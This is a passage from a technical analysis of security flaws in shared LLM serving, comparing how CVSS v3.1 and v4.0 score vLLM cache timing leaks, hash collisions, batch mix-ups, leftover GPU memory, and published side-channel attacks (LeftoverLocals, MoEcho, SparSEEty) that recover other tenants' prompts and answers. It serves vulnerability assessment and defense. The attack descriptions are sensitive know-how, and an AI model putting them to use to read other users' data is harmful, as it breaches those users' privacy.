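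Load-dependent answers only partly fit the definition of a multi-tenant inference artifact. If the clinic had a private server, the law firm's traffic could not change the clinic's answers, but the clinic's own traffic still could. Load-dependent answers also don't fit the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability well. Someone could flood the server to change the batch size, but they could not choose which answer the clinic gets, and the possible answers have almost equal scores in the model. Most services don't promise identical answers, so the variation doesn't violate a security policy.

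The strongest reason to treat the variation as a security problem is that some applications act on a single word. If the clinic's tool sorts messages into "urgent" and "routine", and the model scores the two labels almost equally, the law firm's traffic could change which one a message gets. But a tool that bases a patient's care on such a small difference is unreliable even on a private server, and the clinic should fix the tool, for example by sending close cases to a person.

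If a provider promises that other customers' traffic will not affect results, a bug that breaks this promise would violate a stated policy. A CVE record would then be appropriate if the policy concerned security. If the attacker needs an ordinary account but no user interaction, with Attack Complexity High and Integrity Low, the flaw would score 3.1, the same as the hash collision without user interaction.

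## Leaks through GPU memory and shared hardware

A GPU doesn't normally erase memory when a program has finished with it. The old data stays there until another program overwrites it. This is harmless as long as every program writes to its memory before reading it. In June 2026, GitHub published CVE-2026-53923, which describes a flaw that can make vLLM compute with memory it has never written. According to MITRE's *vLLM GGUF Kernels* (2026), that memory may contain data from other users' requests. Version 0.5.5 introduced the flaw, and version 0.23.1rc0 fixed it.

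### A matrix with an unwritten part

GGUF is a file format for models with compressed weights. Before vLLM can multiply by such weights, it may have to expand them into ordinary numbers. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3403* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory, traces the error through the code:

1. vLLM reserves GPU memory for the whole expanded matrix, with m rows and n columns, but doesn't clear it.
2. It calculates the number of entries, m × n, as a 64-bit number and passes it to a function that accepts only 32 bits.
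3. If the number is too large, the function receives a smaller one and expands only that many entries.
4. The rest of the matrix keeps whatever the memory held before, and the model uses it without any error message.

The advisory's example is a matrix of 65,536 by 65,536, which has 2^32 entries. The lower 32 bits of that number are zero, so vLLM would expand nothing and the whole matrix would hold old data. With 65,600 columns, vLLM would expand only the first 4,194,304 entries, or about 0.1 percent of the matrix.

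The matrices in ordinary models are far below the limit of about 2.1 billion entries. The large matrices inside the layers of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, for example, have about 45 million each. An attacker would therefore have to build a special model file, put it on a public site such as Hugging Face and wait for an operator to load it. The advisory lists three more affected functions, but in those the shortened number is a single dimension, which would have to exceed 2.1 billion by itself.

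The code shows that part of the matrix can stay unwritten. The advisory's claim that this part holds another tenant's data is an inference, and the advisory reports no test in which anyone recovered such data. A vLLM server normally runs one model, so the clinic's data would be in that memory only if the clinic used the attacker's model too. Even then, what is left there might be weights from another layer. The attacker would also have to infer the leftover data from its effect on the model's answers. A model with so many wrong weights would probably write nonsense, and the operator would notice, unless the attacker had designed the model so that this matrix rarely affected its answers.

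### Why the same flaw scored 5.3 and 7.5

GitHub scored the flaw only in CVSS v4.0, at 5.3. NIST's *CVE-2026-53923 Detail* (2026) at first showed no other score, but two days after publication, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026) listed a v3.1 score of 7.5. The v3.1 vector describes a network attack of Low complexity that needs no privileges or user interaction, leaves Scope Unchanged, and has a High impact on confidentiality but none on integrity or availability. NIST most likely set this score, because exploitDog's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026), an entry in a Russian vulnerability database, gives NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) as the source. In April, NIST had stopped routinely rescoring flaws, but it may have made an exception because GitHub had supplied no v3.1 score.

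GitLab's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026) lets readers separate the effect of the CVSS version from the effect of the metric values. GitLab's v3.1 vector makes the same choices as GitHub's, with User Interaction set to Required in place of v4.0's Passive, and scores 5.4.

| Scorer | CVSS version | User Interaction | Confidentiality | Integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 4.0 | Passive | Low | Low | 5.3 |
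| GitLab | 3.1 | Required | Low | Low | 5.4 |
| NVD | 3.1 | None | High | None | 7.5 |

The CVSS version therefore accounts for 0.1 points of the gap, and the choice of values accounts for 2.1. Changing only User Interaction to None in GitLab's vector gives a score of 6.5, as does changing only the two impact values to NVD's.

GitHub's choices fit the advisory better. Setting User Interaction to Required is right here because an operator has to load the attacker's file, although that value fits the other vLLM flaws poorly. Rating Confidentiality as High would be justified only if an attacker could count on getting seriously damaging data, and the advisory gives no reason to expect that.

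Even Integrity Low may be too high, because someone whose model the operator has already loaded can make that model give wrong answers without this flaw. With Integrity None, the v3.1 score is 4.3, the same score that exploitDog attributes to Red Hat. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53923 vllm* (2026) rates the flaw as low severity. A security team that handles High scores first would treat this flaw as urgent if it used NVD's score, but as routine with any of the others.

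### LeftoverLocals

Researchers had already shown that leftover GPU memory can reveal a conversation. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed CVE-2023-4969, which it described in *LeftoverLocals* (2024). The flaw concerns local memory, a small, fast area where a GPU program keeps numbers it needs repeatedly. On the affected GPUs, a program could read what the previous program had left there, even if the two belonged to different users.

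The researchers attacked a seven-billion-parameter model running on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT under llama.cpp, an open-source engine. They recovered about 5.5 megabytes per read and about 181 megabytes per query, which matches one read for each of the model's roughly 33 layers.

The leak exposes too little data to copy a model, but enough to recognize a public one from fragments of its weights. The attacker can then download the same model and concentrate on the last layer. This layer's input is a list of numbers that takes up only about four kilobytes, so all of it fits into local memory. With this input and the weights, the attacker can repeat the last step of the calculation and get the next token of the victim's answer. The recovered text had some doubled, missing or wrong words, but Trail of Bits judged it more than sufficient to understand the response.

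The demonstration depended on replacing llama.cpp's own multiplication routine in the victim's software. That routine stored partial results in local memory instead of the full list, so the researchers substituted one that followed common GPU practice. They wrote that a more complex calculation would work against the original routine, but did not demonstrate it.

Researchers tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Google confirmed it on some Imagination GPUs. Nvidia and Arm said their devices were not affected, and the researchers did not observe the leak on Intel's. *CVE-2023-4969* (2024), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists AMD's MI300X, a data center accelerator, among the affected products. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes the company's remedy, an operating mode that prevents processes from running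 in parallel and clears registers between them, so customers can no longer use the same chip at the same time.

Aqua Security's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) lists the same vector from NVD and Red Hat. It describes a Local attack of Low complexity by someone with Low privileges, without user interaction. Scope is Changed, and the only harm is a High loss of confidentiality:

```
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85                 = 2.01
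Impact         = 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)^15  = 3.99
Base score     = Roundup(1.08 × (2.01 + 3.99))                    = 6.5
```

Scope Changed is easier to justify here than for the leaks inside vLLM, because the two customers run separate programs that the operating system is supposed to keep apart.

### Recovering text from which experts ran

An attacker may be able to infer a victim's text without reading any of the victim's data. In a mixture-of-experts model, the text determines which experts process each token, so the pattern of expert activity carries information about the text. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover prompts and answers from this pattern.

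During prefill, the attacker learns only how many tokens each expert processes. During decoding, the model handles one token at a time, so the attacker can learn which experts processed each one. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, the main model tested, uses six of 64 experts per token in each of 26 layers. Beforehand, the attacker runs the same model on known text and trains a classifier to link patterns of expert use to words.

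Ding and colleagues observed the experts through two timing side channels on CPUs and one on GPUs. A second GPU method used Nvidia's profiling tool to count the parallel threads each expert started. The CPU attacks require the attacker to run a program on the same core as the victim's, and the GPU attacks require access to the same GPU and its performance counters. In all of the attacks, the attacker and the victim also share the software library that runs the model.

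| Goal, with DeepSeek-V2 Lite | Experts recorded directly | Processor side channel | GPU side channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the illness in a health record | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Recover the tokens of an answer | 93.6% | 92.8% | 82.5% |

The result in the first row comes from a narrow test, in which the classifier chose among 116 illnesses in short records that followed known templates. For short descriptions in free text, it named the right illness 56.5 percent of the time, compared with the 0.9 percent expected from guessing. Recovery of answers fell to between 68 and 86 percent when the classifier had learned from a different kind of text. Ding and colleagues measured both of these results by recording the experts directly, so an attack through a real side channel would probably be somewhat less accurate.

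They also tested Qwen1.5-MoE, TinyMixtral and the image model DeepSeek-VL2. TinyMixtral, which has only four large experts per layer, leaked much less. Its activity revealed the illness in 47.3 percent of short templated records and 9.5 percent of short free-text ones.

The side-channel tests ran on a single workstation. The attack recovered the expert sequence less accurately when other users ran their own copies of the model on it. A serving engine that batches requests should make the attack harder still, because each expert's load would combine tokens from several tenants.

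### Recovering text from which neurons ran

In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) exploited a similar pattern at a finer scale. For each token, many of a model's neurons may stay inactive, and engines such as PowerInfer save time by not reading those neurons' weights. The victim's engine ran inside a confidential virtual machine, which uses Intel's TDX technology to keep its memory secret even from the host computer running it.

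The host still manages the machine's memory. It can block a page (a fixed-size piece of memory) and detect when the virtual machine tries to use it. In the five models tested, a neuron's weights take up more than one page, so an attempt to read a blocked page reveals that a particular neuron was active. The attacker later tests possible next tokens on a copy of the model, starting with the most likely, until one produces the same pattern of active neurons.

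Fifteen yes-or-no signals can in principle distinguish 32,768 tokens, about the size of the smallest vocabulary tested. Some models needed more in practice, but 100 neurons were enough to recover prompts and answers with a BLEU score above 0.95 for every model. BLEU measures how closely two texts match, and 1 means they are identical. The remaining errors could still matter in a patient's record. With fewer neurons, for example, one recovered date read 2001 instead of 1984. Monitoring slowed the service by 3.7 to 7.2 percent.

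The five models were OPT-6.7b, ReluLLaMA-7B, Nemotron-3-8B, Llama-2-7b and Gemma-7b. Llama and Gemma don't naturally have many inactive neurons, so Jo and colleagues made the engine ignore the weaker half. The attack also needs the calculation to run on a CPU. When they assumed that a GPU handled the busier half of the neurons, the score for OPT fell to 0.03, although three of the models still reached 1. Turning off the shortcut would stop the attack but make the engine considerably slower.

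SparSEEty falls outside the definition of a multi-tenant inference artifact because each user already has a separate virtual machine, and the host would still be present if there were no other tenants.

### Can an ordinary tenant get close enough?

Under FIRST's definitions, all three hardware attacks have a Local Attack Vector because the attacker has to run code on the machine. The published score for LeftoverLocals uses this value. For the other two, the table uses vectors with Confidentiality High and Scope Changed. MoEcho gets Attack Complexity High and Privileges Required Low. SparSEEty gets Attack Complexity Low because its signals are reliable, and Privileges Required High because the attacker must control the host. The last column shows the score if the same attack worked through a public interface.

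| Attack | What the attacker must control | Score with AV:L | Score with AV:N |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftoverLocals | A program on the same GPU | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| MoEcho | A program on the same core or GPU | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| SparSEEty | The host | 6.0 | 6.8 |

SparSEEty's score also depends on which component has the flaw. If the flaw is in the engine that skips inactive neurons, Scope is Unchanged and the score falls to 4.4.

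CVE-2026-53923 is harder to classify. Every published CVSS string lists the attack vector as Network, which fits the fact that the attacker would read the answers through the service's public interface. But FIRST treats tricking a user into opening a harmful file as Local, which would lower the score from 4.3 to 3.3.

The law firm can't carry out any of the hardware attacks if it only sends prompts to a hosted model, because the service runs only the provider's code. But when customers such as the clinic and the law firm each rent part of a GPU to run their own models, anyone with an account can run a program on the same chip as another customer. Trail of Bits found that the program needed for LeftoverLocals was short and usually required no special privileges.

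The attacker would still have to get onto the right machine, and its GPU would have to be an affected model running without AMD's protective mode. MoEcho is harder to carry out this way because a provider can refuse access to the profiling tool and give each customer whole processor cores, and because separate virtual machines don't normally share the model library that the attack relies on. An ordinary tenant couldn't carry out SparSEEty, but a dishonest employee of the provider or an intruder who has taken over the host could.

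Attack Vector does not record how easily an attacker can gain the access an attack requires. FIRST counts a remote login to the target system as Local access, so a GPU that strangers can rent by the hour gets the same value as a workstation in a locked office. Setting Modified Attack Vector to Network for a rented GPU would misdescribe the attack, which still needs a program running on the GPU.

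## What the CVSS v3.1 scores leave out

All four vLLM flaws described so far let tenants affect or observe one another through something they share. The table shows how the published records describe these flaws. GitHub scored the leftover-memory flaw only in CVSS v4.0, so that row uses GitLab's v3.1 vector. The table omits AV:N, UI:R, S:U and A:N, which all four vectors contain.

| Flaw | What tenants share | Harm | Other v3.1 values | Score | CWE label |
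|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing leak, CVE-2025-46570 | Prefix cache | A tenant confirms a guess about another's prompt | AC:H, PR:L, C:L, I:N | 2.6 | CWE-208, Observable Timing Discrepancy |
| Hash collision, CVE-2025-25183 | Prefix cache | A tenant changes another's answer | AC:H, PR:L, C:N, I:L | 2.6 | CWE-354, Improper Validation of Integrity Check Value |
| Batch mix-up, CVE-2026-73558 | Batch | A tenant receives another's result | AC:H, PR:N, C:H, I:N | 5.3 | CWE-190, Integer Overflow or Wraparound |
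| Leftover memory, CVE-2026-53923 | GPU memory | A tenant's data enters another's computation | AC:L, PR:N, C:L, I:L | 5.4 | CWE-681, Incorrect Conversion between Numeric Types; CWE-200, Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor |

Nobody could tell from these vectors that the flaws cross from one customer to another.

### Looking for a common label

The last column lists each flaw's labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's numbered catalog of software and hardware weakness types. Counting cross-tenant flaws in serving engines would require a label that their records share, but these four flaws have five labels between them, and no label appears twice. Most of the labels name the programming mistake, and the same mistake can cause a flaw that has nothing to do with tenants.

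Flaws with similar effects can also have different labels. Both the hash collision and CVE-2025-46722, the image-cache flaw, can make vLLM reuse a cache entry computed from different content. But Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026010788* (2026) classifies the image-cache flaw as an incomplete comparison with missing factors.

The closest entry is MITRE's CWE-488, Exposure of Data Element to Wrong Session. It covers products that don't properly separate the states of different sessions, so that the wrong session receives or uses data. MITRE's example is a web program that stores each visitor's name in a variable shared by all visitors. If two people arrive at nearly the same time, the program may greet the first by the second's name.

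This definition fits the batch mix-up well, because one request reads another's numbers. It also fits the hash collision, in which the clinic's request uses keys and values from an attacker's text, and the leftover-memory flaw if the old data belonged to another tenant. The timing leak fits less well, because although the attacker's request reuses the clinic's blocks, they contain the same numbers the engine would have computed anyway. The information leaks through the time saved, so CWE-208 describes this flaw better, and MITRE warns against forcing a flaw into an entry.

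Some numbering authorities already use CWE-488 for cross-tenant flaws. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 81 records with this label. One, from July 2026, concerns a server that lets AI tools operate the infrastructure software Terraform. The server could carry out one user's commands with another user's access token.

The broader entry CWE-668, Exposure of Resource to Wrong Sphere, could cover more of these flaws, but it would also cover a private file left on a public web server. MITRE prefers labels as specific as CWE-488.

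A record can have more than one CWE label, so GitHub could label both the cause and the effect of a flaw. MITRE's record of the leftover-memory flaw has one label for the faulty conversion and another for the exposure. If GitHub added CWE-488 to its record of the batch mix-up, people could find it when searching for leaks between users and still see that an integer overflow caused it.

### Can Scope express a tenant boundary?

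Scope is the only metric in the vector that could show that an attack crossed a boundary. Scope is Unchanged in every v3.1 vector for the four flaws, including the vector, scored 7.5, that the Japanese site Secualive lists for the leftover-memory flaw.

Scope could reasonably be scored as Changed. FIRST says Scope changes when the impact "breaches a security/trust boundary" and reaches components outside the flawed component's security scope. According to its User Guide, the boundary can be artificial, like a sandbox, and the flaw then usually lies in the component that controls the boundary. From the clinic's point of view, the shared engine controls such a boundary, because the clinic relies on it to keep tenants apart.

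However, the boundary must separate components. FIRST's glossary defines a software component as a program or module containing instructions to be executed. Resources are what components access, modify or consume. Prompts, cached blocks and answers are therefore resources, and a flaw that exposes them inside one engine harms only one component.

It is also doubtful that the engine counts as a security authority between tenants. An authority has to define and enforce which users or processes may access which resources. vLLM's optional access key controls who may use certain routes, but not whose cached blocks a request may reuse. When proposing the salt, dr75 wrote that a simple way to divide the cache between groups was missing. Shared inference is nevertheless the primary use of vLLM, according to OSV's copy of the leftover-memory advisory.

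If the provider gives each tenant a salt, the engine enforces a rule between tenants. But a flaw that bypassed the salts would still be scored as Scope Unchanged, because the engine governs both tenants' data, so better isolation inside the engine doesn't make its failure easier to record.

In cross-site scripting, an attacker uses a flawed website to run code in a visitor's browser. FIRST scores this as a Scope change because the browser is a separate component. The clinic's summarizing tool, which receives a wrong answer because of the hash collision, is also a separate program. But it only handles the answer as text, much as a browser displays an altered web page. The User Guide counts altered pages as a loss of integrity in the web service.

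| How the provider separates tenants | Scope of a leak between them | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One engine without salts | Unchanged | The harm stays within one component. |
| One engine with a salt for each tenant | Unchanged | The engine governs both sides. |
| A gateway with an engine that serves only that gateway | Unchanged | The engine belongs to the gateway's security scope. |
| Separate applications that share an engine | Disputed | The applications have their own authorities, but the attacker reads a copy held by the engine. |
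| Separate containers or virtual machines | Changed | Each has its own authority, distinct from the host's. |

Setting Scope to Changed would raise the scores slightly, but not enough to move any flaw into a higher rating. The timing leak and the hash collision would rise from 2.6 to 3.0, the batch mix-up from 5.3 to 6.1, and the leftover-memory flaw from 5.4 to 6.1. The leftover-memory flaw would also have a vector typical of cross-site scripting, so readers still couldn't tell that it involved tenants.

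GitHub therefore used Scope correctly. CVSS v3.1 has no metric for a boundary between tenants that one program serves.

### A container escape that scored 9.0

CVSS v3.1 works better when an attacker's own program crosses the boundary. A container packages a program and isolates it from other programs on the same machine. Nvidia's Container Toolkit gives containers access to GPUs. CVE-2025-23266, published in July 2025, is a flaw in the steps the toolkit performs while a container is starting.

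Wiz, the security company that discovered the flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, explains in *NVIDIAScape* that a malicious container could gain full control of the host machine. Many cloud AI services use the toolkit. A customer renting part of an affected machine could therefore have reached other customers' programs and data.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) gives a score of 9.0 and a vector that Intruder's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) attributes to Nvidia. The vector describes an Adjacent attack of Low complexity that needs Low privileges and no user interaction. Scope is Changed, and the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability is High. FIRST's formula gives the same result:

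```
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85                     = 2.27
ISS            = 1 − (1 − 0.56)^3                                    = 0.915
Impact         = 7.52 × (0.915 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.915 − 0.02)^15   = 6.05
Base score     = Roundup(1.08 × (2.27 + 6.05))                        = 9.0
```

Changed is the right value for Scope because the container and the host have separate authorities, as in FIRST's example of a virtual machine. With Scope Unchanged, the score would fall from 9.0 to 8.0 and the rating from Critical to High. Total control of the machine raises the score more than crossing the boundary does. If the attacker could only read data, the score would be 6.8 even with Scope Changed.

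Nvidia's choice of Adjacent for the Attack Vector is open to question, because the attacker runs code on the target machine, which FIRST normally treats as Local. With Local, the score would be 8.8, which is High. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* also rates the flaw below Critical, as Important, citing the attack's prerequisites and the context in which the code runs.

Even this vector does not identify tenants. It would be the same for a developer who ran an untrusted container on a private workstation, because Scope records only that the attack got from the container to the host. The CWE label doesn't identify them either, since NIST's *CVE-2025-23266 Detail* (2025) lists CWE-426, Untrusted Search Path, which again names the cause.

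### Tenants, repeated guesses and changing load

CVSS v3.1 has no metric for how many tenants a flaw exposes, because FIRST treats the number of customers as outside the scope of CVSS. A Confidentiality rating of High can mean that the attacker obtains everything in the component, but it doesn't indicate how many tenants' data the component holds. The closest is the Confidentiality Requirement, an environmental metric for how much a disclosure would hurt an organization. According to the User Guide, the amount of data may influence this metric, but less than the type of data does.

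CVSS v3.1 can account for repeated queries more easily. FIRST's general rule is to score the final outcome that the analyst is confident an attacker can reach. If a hundred reliable tests would reveal which of a hundred people are patients of a cancer clinic, the analyst can score the disclosure of the whole list. FIRST's definition of Availability High includes an attack that uses up a little memory each time until the service stops. Its definition of Confidentiality has no matching example of an attacker building a list by confirming one patient's name at a time.

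CVSS v3.1 has a metric for the accumulated harm. GitHub's rating of Low suits a single test, but MITRE's record does not show how many tests GitHub had in mind. CVSS v3.1 has no separate metric for the number of queries, since Attack Complexity does not measure the amount of effort.

CVSS v3.1 deliberately leaves differences in configuration out of the base score. Analysts assume the vulnerable settings, and an operator with safer ones can adjust the score with environmental metrics. Changes in load are harder to record. The temporal metrics cover exploit code, fixes and confidence in the report, not conditions that vary during the day. FIRST lets scorers publish several base scores for a flaw that behaves differently across versions, platforms or operating systems, but does not extend this to busy and quiet periods. A scorer who publishes only one of those scores must use the highest. Applying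 the same principle to load would favor scoring a timing leak for quiet hours, when its score would be highest.

### Passive victims and accidental leaks

User Interaction is Required in all four vectors, but that value suits only the leftover-memory flaw, in which the operator has to load the attacker's file. The other three flaws need only an ordinary request from the victim, so the v3.1 value None would suit them better, but GitHub didn't use it. Neither value can show that the victim has to be using the service at the right time.

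CVSS v3.1 has no metric for accidental harm. FIRST's glossary defines a successful attack as one in which an attacker causes harm by using a weakness, but the batch mix-up can happen without an attacker whenever a batch is large enough. The scorer still has to rate how hard it would be to cause the mix-up on purpose, and the resulting High Attack Complexity lowers the score from 6.5 to 5.3. The lower score gives the clinic little information about how often the accident will happen, since a server that regularly runs batches of that size could leak regularly.

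Describing the flaw through an attacker suits the hash collision much better, because almost all of the danger came from someone constructing a collision. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025) estimates how often two texts would get the same fingerprint by chance once the fingerprints are no longer predictable. With a cache of 50,000 messages and an average prompt length of 300, it would happen about once in a trillion requests, so a service with ten million requests a day could expect one in about 270 years.

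### What environmental metrics can restore

In defense of CVSS, base scores are not meant to measure the danger to one service. Environmental metrics serve that purpose, and they can change the result considerably. Suppose a provider serves clinics. Patient records belong to the most sensitive class of data, which according to the User Guide calls for a Confidentiality Requirement of High if the data is not encrypted in storage. This multiplies the weight of Confidentiality by 1.5. For the timing leak, the calculation becomes:

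```
Modified ISS        = 1 − (1 − 1.5 × 0.22)      = 0.33
Modified Impact     = 6.42 × 0.33               = 2.1186
Environmental score = Roundup(2.1186 + 1.1818)  = 3.4
```

The provider can also replace base values that don't suit its service. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Published base score | 2.6 | Low |
| Confidentiality Requirement High | 3.4 | Low |
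| Modified User Interaction None | 3.8 | Low |
| Modified Confidentiality High | 7.1 | High |
| Modified Attack Complexity Low | 8.3 | High |

The last two rows apply only if a confirmed guess would do direct, serious damage, and the last one also needs an attack that works reliably on that server. Environmental metrics can also give different scores to flaws with the same base score. The User Guide recommends an Integrity Requirement of High for data used directly in health decisions. A provider more worried about wrong answers than leaks can set only that requirement to High, which raises the hash collision's score to 3.4 and leaves the timing leak's at 2.6.

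The timing leak's low base score is also defensible by itself. Each test only confirms or rules out a guess the attacker already has, and other traffic can hide the timing difference. A higher base score would overstate the flaw's severity for installations whose prompts contain nothing sensitive. vLLM's *Security Policy* likewise lists side channels and hash collisions as examples of low-severity problems.

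This argument does not apply to the batch mix-up, which may give the recipient a copy of another user's result. vLLM's policy describes moderate flaws, those scoring from 4.0 to 6.9, as ones that do not allow a data breach. Developers normally fix them in public, without first privately warning the companies that distribute vLLM. The batch mix-up scored 5.3, which puts it in this range, although GitHub rated its loss of confidentiality High. The project can make exceptions, but someone has to consider more than the score to see that one is needed.

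Environmental metrics handle differences in configuration well, and they let an operator correct a doubtful value for User Interaction or Confidentiality. But they allow only one value at a time for load. They can't represent the boundary between tenants, because Modified Scope has the same definition as Scope, and they can't record the number of tenants or account for accidents. The facts needed to score a hosted service are also split between the clinic, which knows how sensitive its prompts are, and the provider, which knows which caches use salts and how busy the servers get.

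FIRST does allow others to add what is missing. Under the User Guide's rules for extensions, anyone can define a new group of metrics, provided they leave the existing metrics and formulas alone and publish the new values in a separate string. A hypothetical extension for tenants might add this string to the batch mix-up's vector:

```
EXT:1.0/TB:Y/TE:M/AN:N
```

Here TB:Y would mean that data crossed a tenant boundary, TE:M that many tenants were exposed, and AN:N that the harm needs no attacker. Nagaraja and Bahsi are therefore right that v3.1 has no "native" way to represent these effects, although its rules allow extensions that could. FIRST does not officially approve extensions, and the second string would not help anyone choose what to fix until databases and scanners could read it.

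## Scoring the same flaws in CVSS v4.0

FIRST released CVSS v4.0 in November 2023 and removed Scope, the only v3.1 metric that could show an attack crossing a boundary. Analysts now rate harm to the flawed system and harm to other systems separately. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) has eleven base metrics instead of eight, and some address problems with scoring the vLLM flaws in v3.1.

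### The new metrics

CVSS v4.0 splits v3.1's Attack Complexity metric in two. Attack Complexity (AC) is now High only if the attacker must get around a security measure or first obtain a secret specific to the target. Attack Requirements (AT) covers conditions that arise from how the system is deployed or what it is doing at the time. It is Present if, for example, the attacker must win a race condition, and None if the attack works in all or most installations. FIRST explains in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) that it split the metric because v3.1 imposed the same penalty for defeating a defense as for repeating an attack until the timing was right.

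The obstacles to exploiting the timing leak are the server's load and the state of its cache. Neither is a defense, so they belong under Attack Requirements (AT), which is Present, and Attack Complexity (AC) is Low.

User Interaction keeps the value None but replaces Required with Passive and Active. Passive means that the victim has limited, involuntary contact with the system and "the attacker's payload", and Active means that the victim interacts with them in a specific, conscious way. None fits the timing leak because the clinic has no contact with anything of the attacker's, while Passive fits the hash collision because the clinic's request uses blocks that the attacker planted. However, one of FIRST's examples of Passive is a victim who merely uses an application that sends traffic over a compromised network, and an analyst could cite it to choose Passive for the timing leak too.

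Confidentiality, integrity and availability each have two metrics, one for the vulnerable system (VC, VI, VA) and one for any subsequent system (SC, SI, SA).

### From a vector to a score

Version 4.0 bases its scores on expert comparisons instead of a formula that multiplies weights. FIRST's working group sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets, called MacroVectors, and asked experts to compare the sets in pairs and pick the more severe one. It then ranked the sets with Elo, a method for ranking chess players from game results. Five members marked where Low, Medium, High and Critical should begin, and the group averaged their answers.

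To find a vector's set, the calculator gives it a level in each of six groups, with 0 the most severe:

| Group | Metrics | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AV, PR, UI | AV:N, PR:N and UI:N | One or two of these, and not AV:P | All others |
| 2 | AC, AT | AC:L and AT:N | All others | – |
| 3 | VC, VI, VA | VC and VI High | Any other High | No High |
| 4 | SC, SI, SA | A danger to human safety | Any High | No High |
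| 5 | Exploit Maturity | Attacked, or not defined | Proof of concept | Unreported |
| 6 | VC, VI, VA with the organization's requirements | A High impact where the requirement is High | All others | – |

The six levels form a number such as 112201. Debian's *constants4.py*, a file in the Linux distribution's copy of a CVSS library, lists a score for each number, which applies to the most severe vectors in that set. For milder vectors, the calculator code from FIRST and Red Hat (2023) takes the difference in score between the set and the next lower set in each group, multiplies it by how far the vector is toward that lower set, and subtracts the average of the results from the listed score. The code treats groups 3 and 6 as one group and leaves any group without a lower set out of the average.

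Nagaraja and Bahsi used v3.1 because most of the vulnerabilities they drew on had v3.1 scores. They expected to move to v4.0 later simply by replacing the metric weights. But v4.0 has no separate exploitability score that could use those weights, so they would have to devise one.

### Two vectors for the timing leak

Cybersecurity Help and Fluid Attacks have both published v4.0 vectors for CVE-2025-46570. Both assign AV:N, PR:L and VC:L and rate every other impact metric as None, but they disagree on AC, AT and UI.

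| | Cybersecurity Help | Fluid Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Complexity | Low | High |
| Attack Requirements | Present | None |
| User Interaction | Active | Passive |
| Set | 112201 | 112201 |
| Starting score | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Group 1 reduction | (2.3 − 1.0) × 2/4 = 0.65 | (2.3 − 1.0) × 1/4 = 0.325 |
| Average with group 5, which is 0 | 0.325 | 0.1625 |
| Base score | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The 0.1 difference comes entirely from User Interaction. The disagreement about AC and AT doesn't affect the score, because group 2 has only two levels and either obstacle puts a vector in the lower one. A vector with both obstacles would get the same score. FIRST separated defenses from timing conditions because v3.1 penalized them equally, but v4.0 still does.

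Fluid Attacks' v4.0 vector, listed beside GitHub's v3.1 vector, looks like a direct translation of it. Attack Complexity stays High, and Required user interaction becomes Passive. But in v4.0, High means that the attacker evades a defense or obtains a secret, and neither happens here. Cybersecurity Help chose better values for Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements, and its description names a condition that fits Attack Requirements, an attacker who shares a server with the victim. Its choice of Active for user interaction is worse, because the clinic does nothing with an attacker's payload, consciously or not.

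Cybersecurity Help also sets Exploit Maturity to Unreported, which moves the vector to set 112221 and lowers the score to 0.4. Unreported requires that no proof-of-concept code is publicly known. FIRST's glossary counts "sufficient technical details" as such code, and the vLLM advisory describes how to test for the leak. Proof-of-Concept is therefore easier to defend, and it gives a score of 1.1.

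### Is the other tenant a subsequent system?

The table gives v4.0 scores for the timing leak and the batch mix-up, first treating the clinic's data as part of the vulnerable system and then as part of a subsequent one. In both flaws, the attacker has an ordinary account and the victim only uses the service. For the batch mix-up, the loss of confidentiality stays High, as in GitHub's v3.1 vector.

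| Metric | Timing leak, inside | Timing leak, subsequent | Batch mix-up, inside | Batch mix-up, subsequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV | N | N | N | N |
| AC | L | L | L | L |
| AT | P | P | P | P |
| PR | L | L | L | L |
| UI | N | N | N | N |
| VC | L | N | H | N |
| VI | N | N | N | N |
| VA | N | N | N | N |
| SC | N | L | N | H |
| SI | N | N | N | N |
| SA | N | N | N | N |
| Set | 112201 | 112201 | 111200 | 112101 |
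| Score | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 4.9 |

The timing leak gets the full 2.3 of its set both times. For the batch mix-up, the calculator averages over three groups, two of which contribute nothing:

```
Inside:      (6.1 − 5.2) × 3/8 = 0.34     6.1 − 0.34/3 = 5.99, rounded to 6.0
Subsequent:  (5.8 − 2.3) × 4/5 = 2.80     5.8 − 2.80/3 = 4.87, rounded to 4.9
```

The fractions measure how many steps a vector is below the worst vector in the set. A direct translation of GitHub's v3.1 vector, with PR:N and UI:P, gives the same 6.0 and 4.9.

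Recording that the batch mix-up harmed someone else's system therefore lowers its score by 1.1 points, whereas changing Scope in v3.1 raised the score from 5.3 to 6.1. If an analyst recorded a High loss in both systems, the v4.0 score would be 7.0, rated High, but this would count the same copied answer twice.

The timing leak's score doesn't change because groups 3 and 4 have no level below 2. Once every impact is Low or None, the differences between them don't affect the score. A flaw with all six impacts Low would also score 2.3. According to the User Guide, changing any metric should change the score by at least 0.1, though the specification adds "where possible".

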